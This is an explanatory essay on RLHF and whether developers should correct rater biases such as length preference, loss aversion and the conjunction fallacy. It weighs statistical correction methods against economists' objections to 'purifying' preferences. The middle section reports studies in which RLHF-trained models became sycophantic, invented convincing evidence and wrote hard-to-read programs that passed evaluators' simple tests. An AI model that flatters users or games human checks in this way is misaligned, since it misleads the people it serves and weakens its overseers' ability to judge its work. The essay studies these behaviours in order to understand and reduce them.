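# Correcting for behavioural biases in human feedback to AI systems

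## How human feedback trains AI systems, and what correcting it means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgments of their answers. People compare answers and say which they prefer, and developers adjust the system to produce more answers of the preferred kind. People may favour the longer answer, the one they read first, or the one that agrees with them, and these biases may be stronger when they are tired. A developer who notices such a bias can leave the feedback as it is or correct for it. Correcting is controversial because it can mean replacing what people said with what someone else thinks they meant. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) present the problem to AI researchers as a short list of open questions. Their paper grew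 out of a workshop in Berkeley on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

### From a comparison to a trained system

Raters, the people who give the judgments, include paid annotators who work through a contractor and ordinary users who click on the better of two replies. A rater sees a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax form, and picks one of two answers from the system. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several ways of asking for this choice. A common one is a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early interface at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had eight points and no tie, but the developers still reduced the rater's answer to A or B before training on it. The choice is also only relative, so a rater who faces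 two wrong answers picks the less wrong one, and it still enters the data as the "chosen" answer.

Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second AI model that gives each answer a numerical score called a reward. Training adjusts the model until the answers raters preferred score higher than the ones they did not choose. The model can then score any number of answers that no rater has seen.

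In the last step, the developers train the AI system itself. The system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the system's original behaviour. This training also reinforces any bias the reward model has picked up. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives length as an example. Raters reward informative answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model can come to reward length itself, and training then pushes the system to write longer answers. Tired or careless raters may also fall back on the rule of thumb that longer is better, which strengthens the link between length and reward.

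Developers also train AI systems on signals other than human judgment. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, they can train on the result, and many teams now use judgments from other AI models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest systems is unknown and that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders therefore study rater bias mostly in research datasets and experiments.

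### The standard choice model

To turn choices into numbers, developers need an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the rewards. The usual one is this formula, a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how closely the rater's choices follow the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks A 62% of the time when β is 0.5, 73% when β is 1, and more than 99% when β is 5. When β is 0, the rater picks at random, whatever the rewards are.

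Fitting a reward model runs the calculation backwards, inferring the reward gap from raters' choices. If 73% of raters chose A and the developer has set β at 1, the gap that best explains their choices is 1. If β were 0.5, the same 73% would imply a gap of 2. The choices in such a comparison determine only the product of β and the gap, so developers normally give β one constant value. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that this treats every rater as equally reliable on every comparison and every departure from the rewards as random.

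The formula also assumes that there is a reward to find. RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward function that people's preferences reflect "up to noise", in the words of Conitzer and colleagues. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) breaks this assumption into parts: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many raters recovers the signal when they disagree. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the premises that preferences exist and that they can be measured back to Aristotle and Bentham, and note that some behavioural economists reject the first premise. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), who work within the framework, write r for the "true" reward function in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, but concede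 in a footnote that there may be no such function where only subjective taste can judge the output. In this debate, a true preference is the one a rater is assumed to have apart from the influence of bias, and researchers disagree about whether raters have one.

### Noise, bias and honest disagreement

Raters who see the same two answers often choose differently, and one rater may choose differently on two different days. Part of this variation is random noise, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention, which is as likely to help one answer as the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that errors average out as the dataset grows if they are independent across raters and over time, and centred on a stable preference. A persistent push in one direction does not average out, even if every rater works alone. They are concerned that stressful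 annotation work may push raters in this way. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but the statistical point holds for any shared influence.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer, and its length alone adds 0.5 to how good it seems. With β at 1, 62% of raters will choose the longer answer. A developer who asks 100 raters will typically find a share within about five percentage points of 62%, and one who asks 10,000 will typically find a share within half a point. The extra raters make the estimate more precise, but they don't move it closer to the 50% expected without the length bias.

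Honest disagreement is a separate case, in which raters choose differently because they want different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy, and a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical task but annoys people in casual conversation. Work on language data has moved away from treating all such differences as error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) attributes them to ambiguous wording, differing interpretations and real differences in values.

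Averaging hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters favour the detailed answer with a gap of 2, and the other 30% favour the short one just as strongly. About 65% of all choices will go to the detailed answer, and a single reward model with β at 1 will estimate the gap as 0.63, a mild preference that none of the raters has. A population with mild preferences could produce the same 65%, as could one with strong preferences and a lot of noise.

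Raters can also disagree because they interpret the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. They think the standard assumption that disagreement is mostly random error is reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one probably meet those conditions, but judgments about political neutrality or emotional support often will not.

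### Agreed errors and contested ones

The Linda problem, from psychology, is a clear example of a bias. People read about a woman of 31, outspoken and very bright, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then judge whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, but it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability of A and B together can never exceed the probability of A alone, a principle that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They argue that people choose the second option because it is more representative of the Linda they have just read about.

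Horter and colleagues apply the Linda example to RLHF. A rater compares two answers to the Linda question and prefers the one that names the feminist bank teller, so the reward model learns to score the fallacy above the correct answer. Critics of the original experiment have argued that many people take "probable" to mean "plausible" and are not making a mistake about probability. This is a dispute about how people understood the question. Neither side denies the conjunction rule, so there is a right answer to correct towards. Much the same is true when a rater prefers a fluent answer with a false date to a clumsy one with the true date.

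Horter and colleagues mention loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, among the ways human judgment departs from rationality. But someone who turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 has broken no rule of logic. She may be making an error she would regret on reflection, or she may simply mind losing money, as she is entitled to. If raters prefer cautious investment advice because they mind losing money, a developer who corrects for loss aversion will build a system that gives bolder advice than the raters chose.

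A preference for warmth raises the same difficulty. Suppose a user describes a failed job interview, and the rater prefers a reply that opens with sympathy to one that goes straight to the mistakes. One developer will see this as the beginnings of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Another will say that the rater knows what helps a person who has just failed an interview. A preference for longer answers can also be seen either way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists it as a source of error in one place and as a legitimate difference between users in another, and both descriptions are fair.

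A behavioural bias is a systematic influence on judgments that does not average out and that someone believes should not count. Statistics can show that the influence exists and how large it is. The claim that it should not count is a normative assumption about what is a mistake and what is a value, and observing people's behaviour cannot supply that assumption. Later theorems make this precise. Everyone accepts the assumption for the Linda problem, but people disagree about it for loss aversion and warmth, and so they dispute whether to correct for them.

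### Four kinds of correction

A correction is any change a developer makes to feedback, or to its weight or interpretation, because they judge the feedback to be biased. Four kinds are common, and the example of the longer answer illustrates all of them.

The developer can drop the judgment. For example, if a rater seems to have chosen an answer only for its length, the developer can remove that comparison from the dataset before training the reward model.

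The developer can instead keep the comparison but give it less weight, for example by lowering β for that comparison alone, as Horter and colleagues do when another AI model flags a possible bias. When β is close to zero, the formula gives each answer a nearly equal chance of being chosen, whatever the rewards, so the rater's choice provides almost no evidence about which answer is better and barely affects the fit.

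A more ambitious correction is to model the bias and infer the raters' underlying preferences from their choices. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as "inverting" a model of human behaviour. Suppose 73% of raters choose the longer answer, which at β = 1 implies a reward gap of 1. The corrected gap depends on the developer's estimate of how much length contributed. If the estimate is 0.5, the remaining gap is 0.5, as though only 62% had preferred the longer answer. If the estimate is 1.5, the remaining gap is −0.5, and the reward model will rank the shorter answer higher even though most raters chose the longer one.

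Lastly, the developer can change the question. The developer can show raters two answers of equal length, or ask which contains more correct information instead of which is better overall. In the Linda problem, for example, the share of wrong answers fell from about 85% to about 20% when researchers asked how many of 100 people fitting Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. A changed question still reflects the developer's view of what raters should attend to, but the rater makes the new judgment herself, whereas with the other kinds of correction somebody else decides how much her original judgment should count.

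Ghafouri and colleagues would choose among such measures according to what produced the answer. If the rater has no opinion on the matter, they would exclude the answer or give it less weight. If the question caused the problem, they would fix the question. They would keep genuine preferences as training data, even when those preferences conflict.

### Four questions and three answers

Raters do not always have the well-defined, consistent preferences that the training methods assume. Conitzer and colleagues mention research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive once their answers had moral consequences. They ask whether developers should correct for such effects at all, which would seem to require a model in which the effect obscures people's "true" values. They also ask whether those values correspond to anything real, whether a correction might remove valuable information,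 and whether someone could abuse corrections to get rid of inconvenient feedback. Conitzer and colleagues leave all four questions open.

Three main answers have emerged since, or can be drawn from older debates in economics and philosophy. Some hold that developers should correct the feedback, because a system trained on known errors will pass them on to everyone who uses it. Others would take the feedback as given, arguing that developers have neither the evidence nor the standing to say that a rater's choice is not what the rater wants. A third group would change how developers collect feedback, so that raters judge under better conditions and less needs correcting afterwards.

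## The case for correcting biased feedback

Developers collect raters' comparisons to find out what people value in an answer. The argument for correction is that these comparisons are evidence, and evidence with a known bias can be adjusted, just as someone who knows her bathroom scale adds two kilograms subtracts two from the reading. Horter and colleagues think of RLHF as a measurement process with systematically biased data.

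Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, apply the same reasoning to raters. Raters may lack the knowledge, time or clarity of mind to judge an answer accurately, so their feedback may not match their own true preferences. Reward models fitted to such feedback often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness. Singhal and colleagues propose adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what she values. They tested this where raters were likely to be unreliable, and the resulting models gave factuality more weight than models trained by existing methods did.

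People who favour correction also argue that leaving the feedback uncorrected is not neutral, because a model with a constant β already assumes that raters' mistakes are random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats his mistakes as random will predict the next cigarette well but may be wrong about what he values. The same can happen with raters whose mistakes consistently go in one direction.

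Horter and colleagues point out that mental shortcuts help people by saving time, but an AI system is not short of time in the same way and has no need to copy them. A system that does copy them will pass them on to its users, who may accept its advice with little questioning.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Factual accuracy is a good test of whether raters' judgments mislead, because someone can look up the answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score AI answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another group to check the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single preference score can fail to reflect them.

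In a second experiment they varied the tone. They told the AI systems to respond authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly, and did not show these instructions to the raters. The raters' own guidelines asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these were the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

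| Tone of the answers | Raters | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Raters reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, less than a tenth as many in assertive ones, and more than half as many in cautious ones. The cautious answers were probably the most accurate of the three kinds, but raters thought they were the least accurate. One reason for their accuracy may be that they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

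The researchers' own figures are rough, because they knew what they were looking for and their 300 answers were split among five sets of instructions (two of which varied the complexity of the language), leaving only about 60 for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore only two or three answers. The gap between the raters and the researchers is far too large to explain that way.

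This is a favourable case for correction because few raters would say they want false statements, even confident ones. By their own standards, tone should not affect whether they notice an error. It is harder to say that tone should not affect their overall scores, since some raters may like a direct answer. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and perceived quality, but could not tell whether a confident tone made answers seem better or better answers seemed more confident. A developer could correct raters' judgments of fact without removing their preference for directness, but a single preference score combines the two.

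### Training against a biased reward

A biased reward has a larger effect than a biased survey, because training searches for whatever scores well. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a biased reward makes a system more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to endorse a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number s is the strength of the training, and it is higher when the developer sets a weaker penalty for drifting from the original system.

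Suppose a system agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time before training, and 62% of raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user. With β at 1, the reward model will score agreement 0.5 higher. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5s). The system will then agree 41% of the time when s is 1 and 84% of the time when s is 5, although 38% of the raters preferred the correction.

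A majority preference for agreement does not always have this effect. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak training, the direction of the effect depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, which reflect the size of each majority as well as which answer it favours. For example, there might be ten equally common comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of them but only 1% do in the tenth, the average log-odds favour correction.

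To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as a wrong answer the user suggested but was unsure of. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a system write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the rest, which were the majority. The same training pressure therefore makes a system more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

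Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's output. They trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing programs. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the evaluators approved of the output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but it was hardly more correct. They also accepted more of the wrong output. With a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

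The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to run. The evaluators were no less diligent with the trained models. They still used their full three minutes on the passages, and spent slightly longer on the programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

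The models were small and are now old. The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, so some of their errors were probably due more to haste than to any bias in how they think. This matters little for the argument, because training exploited the errors either way. Shapira and colleagues also mention public accounts of deployed systems that blame problems on giving too much weight to short-term approval, as OpenAI did when its chatbot model GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025.

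Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward and leaving the raters' choices as they are. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. In the example above, the penalty is 0.5, and the system still agrees 30% of the time. The researchers prove that the resulting system is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced among all systems no more sycophantic than the original. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what else the raters taught it. They have not tested this minimal penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

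The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement. Users often only hint at their beliefs, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. A system in training may also learn to endorse a user's belief in ways the detector misses. Someone also has to know which beliefs are false, which is manageable for trivia and arithmetic but doesn't help with a bias in what people seem to want.

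### Reading choices through a model of the bias

Evans and colleagues deal with biases of that kind by modelling how a person with certain preferences and a certain bias would behave, then working backwards from her behaviour to her preferences. They study present bias most closely, which is the tendency to give extra weight to rewards available now. They model it with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value (the general formula multiplies d by a constant that differs between people). If d is measured in days, someone who discounts this way will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but will prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

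In one example, Alice sets out towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Under the standard choice model, her final choice implies that the doughnut probably has the higher reward, and her walk towards the café counts as a random error. A recommendation system that learned from Alice this way would recommend more doughnuts to her.

Now suppose that Alice is subject to present bias and does not foresee it. The café is worth 10 to her and the doughnut 6, but her bias divides each value by one plus the number of steps to it. When she sets out, the shop is three steps away and the café five, so the doughnut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the café for 10/6 ≈ 1.7, and she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut counts for its full 6, while the café, two steps further on, counts for 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in. Present bias explains her whole route, and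 the route shows that she values the café more. With these distances, the café must be worth more than one and a half times the doughnut, or she would not have headed for it, and less than three times, or she would have walked past the shop.

A person who does foresee the temptation may take a longer route to avoid the shop. In another example from Evans and colleagues, someone eats at the doughnut shop two times out of three and takes the long way round to the café the third time. Counting visits suggests that she prefers doughnuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour is hard to explain unless she was avoiding the doughnut shop.

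Evans and colleagues had no record of Alice's true preferences to check against, so they asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In the three-visit case, 54% of 50 participants thought she preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that is barely distinguishable from an even split. Another experiment gave clearer support. Its 120 participants already knew that the person liked the café and was well informed, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the route. Without that background, participants more often suggested that the person didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop or liked the second shop better. Evans and colleagues call their work a first step and say the field needs a better standard than other people's guesses.

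The method also depends on having the right model of the bias. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small error in the model can, in specially constructed cases, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. This second result is encouraging because it means an imperfect theory of human behaviour can still be useful, and improving it will help. Horter and colleagues also cite *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) for the finding that explicitly modelling a person's irrationality can improve the inference.

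The more recent *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* applies the approach to people who evaluate AI systems, and proposes modelling what they believe the system has done. For example, if a rater approves of a program because she wrongly believes the system tested it, her approval is evidence that she values tested programs, but little evidence that she would want this one. The paper also shows when feedback remains ambiguous even with such a model.

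Ordinary preference data makes this sort of inference difficult. Alice's route was informative because she changed direction on the way, but a rater who clicks on one of two answers leaves only a single choice, which doesn't show whether she was tempted by the other.

### Giving doubtful choices less weight

Horter and colleagues need much less information. Their method does not require a theory of how each bias works, only an estimate of how likely it is that a particular choice reflects one. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice is biased. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

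β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k determines how sharply β falls as D passes θ. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, β is 0.953 for a choice the judge rates 20% likely to be biased and 0.047 for one it rates 80% likely to be biased.

In a hypothetical example, four raters answer the Linda problem. One prefers the correct answer, and the other three prefer the feminist bank teller. The judge puts D at 0.2 for the first rater and 0.8 for each of the others. Fitting the reward model means finding the reward gap that makes these four choices most probable. If β is 1 for everyone, the best gap is 1.1 in favour of the fallacy, since that predicts a three-to-one split. With the adjusted β values, the best gap is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer. At that gap, the formula gives the first rater's choice a probability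 of 92% and each of the other three choices a probability of 47%, so those three do little to offset the first.

The correction has just as strong an effect when the judge is wrong. If the judge put D at 0.8 for the lone rater and 0.2 for the other three, the best gap would be about 4.9 in favour of the fallacy, which is much worse than with no correction.

The judge scores the rater's choice as well as the question, so a rater with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right keeps nearly full weight, even though the question misleads most people. Scoring the choice turned out to be essential. On a small set of 205 questions, correcting with only the judge's score for the question produced a system that was right 9.4% of the time, about the same as with no correction. Using the judge's score for the choice produced a system that was right 54.6% of the time.

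The main test used CogBias, a much larger collection of questions. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built it for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* to test whether AI models show 30 human biases. Horter and colleagues used the questions for 29 of these biases. They reduced each question to two options, the least biased and the most biased, and treated the least biased as correct. They then created labels, three-quarters of which preferred the biased option, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train Mistral-7B, a small language model.

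The corrected system chose the right option on 67.6% of questions not seen in training, compared with 1.8% for the uncorrected system and 42.4% for the base model before any of this training. Training without the correction exaggerated the bias in the labels, since a quarter of them had favoured the right option. Other constant values of β did no better. A constant changes the size of the estimated gap but not its direction, so the system still learns to prefer the option that most labels favoured.

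Horter and colleagues also varied the share of biased labels. The correction raised the score from 47.9% to 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, and from 1.8% to 53.5% with five biased labels to one correct. A second base model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the three-to-one labels. The training had no significant effect on a separate test of truthfulness, so it did not seem to reduce general accuracy.

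The results behind the 67.6% average varied sharply between biases. The correction improved the score by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The uncorrected system was already right less than 2% of the time, so its score had almost no room to fall. This weakens the case for taking some reassurance, as Horter and colleagues do, from the finding that a poor judge did no further damage.

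### Simulated raters and reference answers

These experiments used no human raters. Horter and colleagues decided how many labels would be biased and in which direction, and every biased label favoured the option that the dataset had marked as biased. Real raters have several biases at once, disagree honestly and make careless mistakes, and nobody has marked which of these caused each choice. The trained systems also only had to choose between A and B, whereas a chatbot's answer may be partly right, too long and kindly worded.

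The method also used reference answers, which every question had, before the final test. Horter and colleagues tried different values of k and θ and kept those that best separated the correct choices from the biased ones. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the judge's scores ran in the right direction, and reversed them where they did not. A developer could do the same for arithmetic or historical dates. But a question such as how sympathetic a reply should be would have no reference answers, so the developer could not tune the method or notice that the judge's scores were backwards.

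For CogBias, they set k to 30 and θ to 0.40, which makes the correction much more abrupt than in the example above. As D goes from 0.35 to 0.45, β falls from 0.82 to 0.18. At a D of 0.8, β is about six in a million, which in effect deletes the choice. Since D depends on which answer the rater chose, a choice keeps its weight if the judge rates it as sound and loses nearly all of it otherwise. This is what everyone would want when the judge is right about the Linda problem, but raters have very little power to override the judge when it is wrong.

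Horter and colleagues acknowledge that "we run the risk of paternalism" in letting a language model decide what is true against people's explicit feedback. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the conjunction fallacy and other errors of probability, such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

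According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which draws on the dataset, CogBias also includes loss aversion and the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. Psychologists have documented both many times, but neither is an agreed error like the conjunction fallacy. In these parts of the dataset, the "correct" option is the one that shows the least aversion to losing, so a system that scores well on them has learned to give losses less weight than people do.

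## The case for taking feedback as it is given

Some would say that developers should train a system on the choices raters actually make, and should not train it to be less averse to losses than people are. There are three separate arguments for this. The first, from economics and philosophy, is that a biased preference often has no truer preference behind it, so there is nothing for a correction to recover. The second, from psychology, is that many supposed biases are sensible rules for the conditions people live in. The third is that although raters are biased, a system with ordinary human biases would be safe enough.

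### Whether there is anything to recover

Welfare economists faced this problem before AI developers did. They traditionally judge how well off people are by whether those people get what they prefer, and infer preferences from choices. This works only if irrelevant circumstances do not change the choices, and experiments show that they often do. Many economists have responded with preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without reasoning errors. A developer who subtracts the effect of length from a reward gap does much the same.

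*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment on coffee mugs. The experimenters asked one group of students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave a second group the mug and asked at which prices they would sell it. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, but the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Owning a mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But an economist who accepts this still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

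Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Energy suppliers sell the same product on complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Everyone would rather pay less for the same energy, and anyone can rank the tariffs by price. A rater who misses a false date is like the energy customer, so this argument does little to weaken the case for correcting factual errors. A rater who prefers a sympathetic reply to a blunt one is more like the students with the mugs, who had no such ranking to tell them how much money a mug was worth.

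An economist who calls some of a person's choices mistakes has to assume that she would choose consistently if she reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues say that this treats her as if she had a perfectly rational agent inside her, trapped in a psychological shell of inattention, limited intelligence and weak will. They find no support for such an agent in psychology. If customers in a cafeteria take whichever food is at the front of the counter, a theory of attention explains why they take cake on one day and fruit on another, and labelling one of these choices "correct" adds nothing to the explanation.

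Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one that evolved later. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that the reflective system can produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself, so it may not be a good candidate for the inner agent.

They then ask what perfect reasoning would achieve. Joe takes whichever food is more prominent, cake or fruit. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but has unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He may still be unable to work out how much health the enjoyment is worth, because no formula gives the answer. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he makes no error by taking the more prominent food, as Joe does. Perhaps he must settle on one ranking anyway to be rational, but he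 might then have to choose it arbitrarily, and his choice would not be evidence of what Joe wants.

### Models of bias and the doctor's problem

The same objection applies to modelling a bias and then removing its effects. Economists have proposed this for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions. The doctor fits a model in which people give extra weight to losses and distort probabilities. She then removes both effects, which leaves preferences that obey expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. That theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

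A well-known pair of choices, the Allais paradox, conflicts with the theory. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. If u is the utility of a prize and u(0) = 0, the first preference requires

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million)

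and the second requires the opposite. The doctor's model explains the pattern by saying that the step from 99% to 100% carries more weight than the step from 10% to 11%, and treats the extra weight as an error about probability.

But the people who make these choices have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. Infante and colleagues conclude that these people behave as if they held false beliefs, which is not evidence that they reasoned from them. Similarly, a model of present bias that uses hyperbolic discounting predicts Alice's detour into the doughnut shop very well, but this does not show that the model's undiscounted values are what she really wants.

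Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice they call regularisation, in which an economist adjusts inconsistent data to fit a model she needs, without claiming to have found anyone's hidden preferences. A developer could justify correcting feedback in the same way, since a reward model needs one number for each answer and the developer has to settle inconsistencies somehow. But the developer could then no longer claim that the corrected system gives raters what they really wanted, and that claim was the main reason for thinking that a correction respects them.

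### The opportunity standard

Sugden's own alternative does not rely on hidden preferences. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) describes Sugden's opportunity criterion, under which a person is better off when she can choose anything she could choose before and something else as well. The criterion compares sets of options without ranking the options within a set, so it works even if her preferences are inconsistent. Sugden thinks economists should advise citizens rather than a benevolent planner. A citizen who knows that her choices vary with the context may still want the people who act for her to respect those choices.

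By the opportunity criterion, a chatbot developer does better to let users choose between long and short answers than to remove the long ones on the theory that nobody really likes them. The criterion is less helpful for training, because a reward model has to score one answer above another and the criterion does not rank individual options. Somebody also has to decide how the chatbot answers users who never change the settings. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" in public policy, make the same point about a cafeteria, where the director has to put some food at the front.

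### Regret, and consistency without an inner agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification in some cases, replied that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without supposing a rational agent inside them. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health matters more to him than sweets, and choosing the cake was a mistake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered with a fuller description of Joe. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks life should have room for spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had been at the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman has to assume that the regret at the mirror reflects Joe's true self, an assumption with political dangers of its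 own. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on the context.

This reply shows that regret does not prove a mistake, but it can still be evidence of one. If Joe regretted the cake in nearly every setting and took a longer route to avoid the cafeteria, few people would attribute his regret to the mirror. A rater's single click gives the developer no such evidence.

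Hausman also suggested measuring preferences in settings free of bias. Infante and colleagues respond that it is hard to say which settings those are. An experimenter can ask people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Neither method is obviously biased, yet the two methods give opposite rankings for some pairs. Developers face a similar choice between asking raters to compare two answers and asking them to score each one separately.

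A defender of purification can also give up the idea of an inner agent and rely on consistency alone. A person's purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were made consistent with as few changes as possible, regardless of how she reasons. Suppose she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires taking fruit instead of cake, and believes that the choice is up to her. Consistency then requires her to intend to take the fruit. If she intends to take the cake, she can become consistent by changing that one intention.

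This answers the objection from psychology, because a set of attitudes can be inconsistent whatever goes on in the person's mind. But she could become just as consistent by dropping her intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change. The defender chooses between the two changes using outside evidence, such as the common experience that health is usually good for people. This evidence is used only to break ties, so someone who consistently prefers cake to health can go on preferring it.

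A rater may want replies that help people improve and also prefer sympathy to criticism after a failed interview. A developer who thinks these preferences conflict cannot tell from the conflict alone which should give way, and people often disagree about how to decide. Consistency could justify a correction only where raters had stated their aims clearly enough to settle the choice, and comparison data does not include those aims.

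### Preferences too vague to correct

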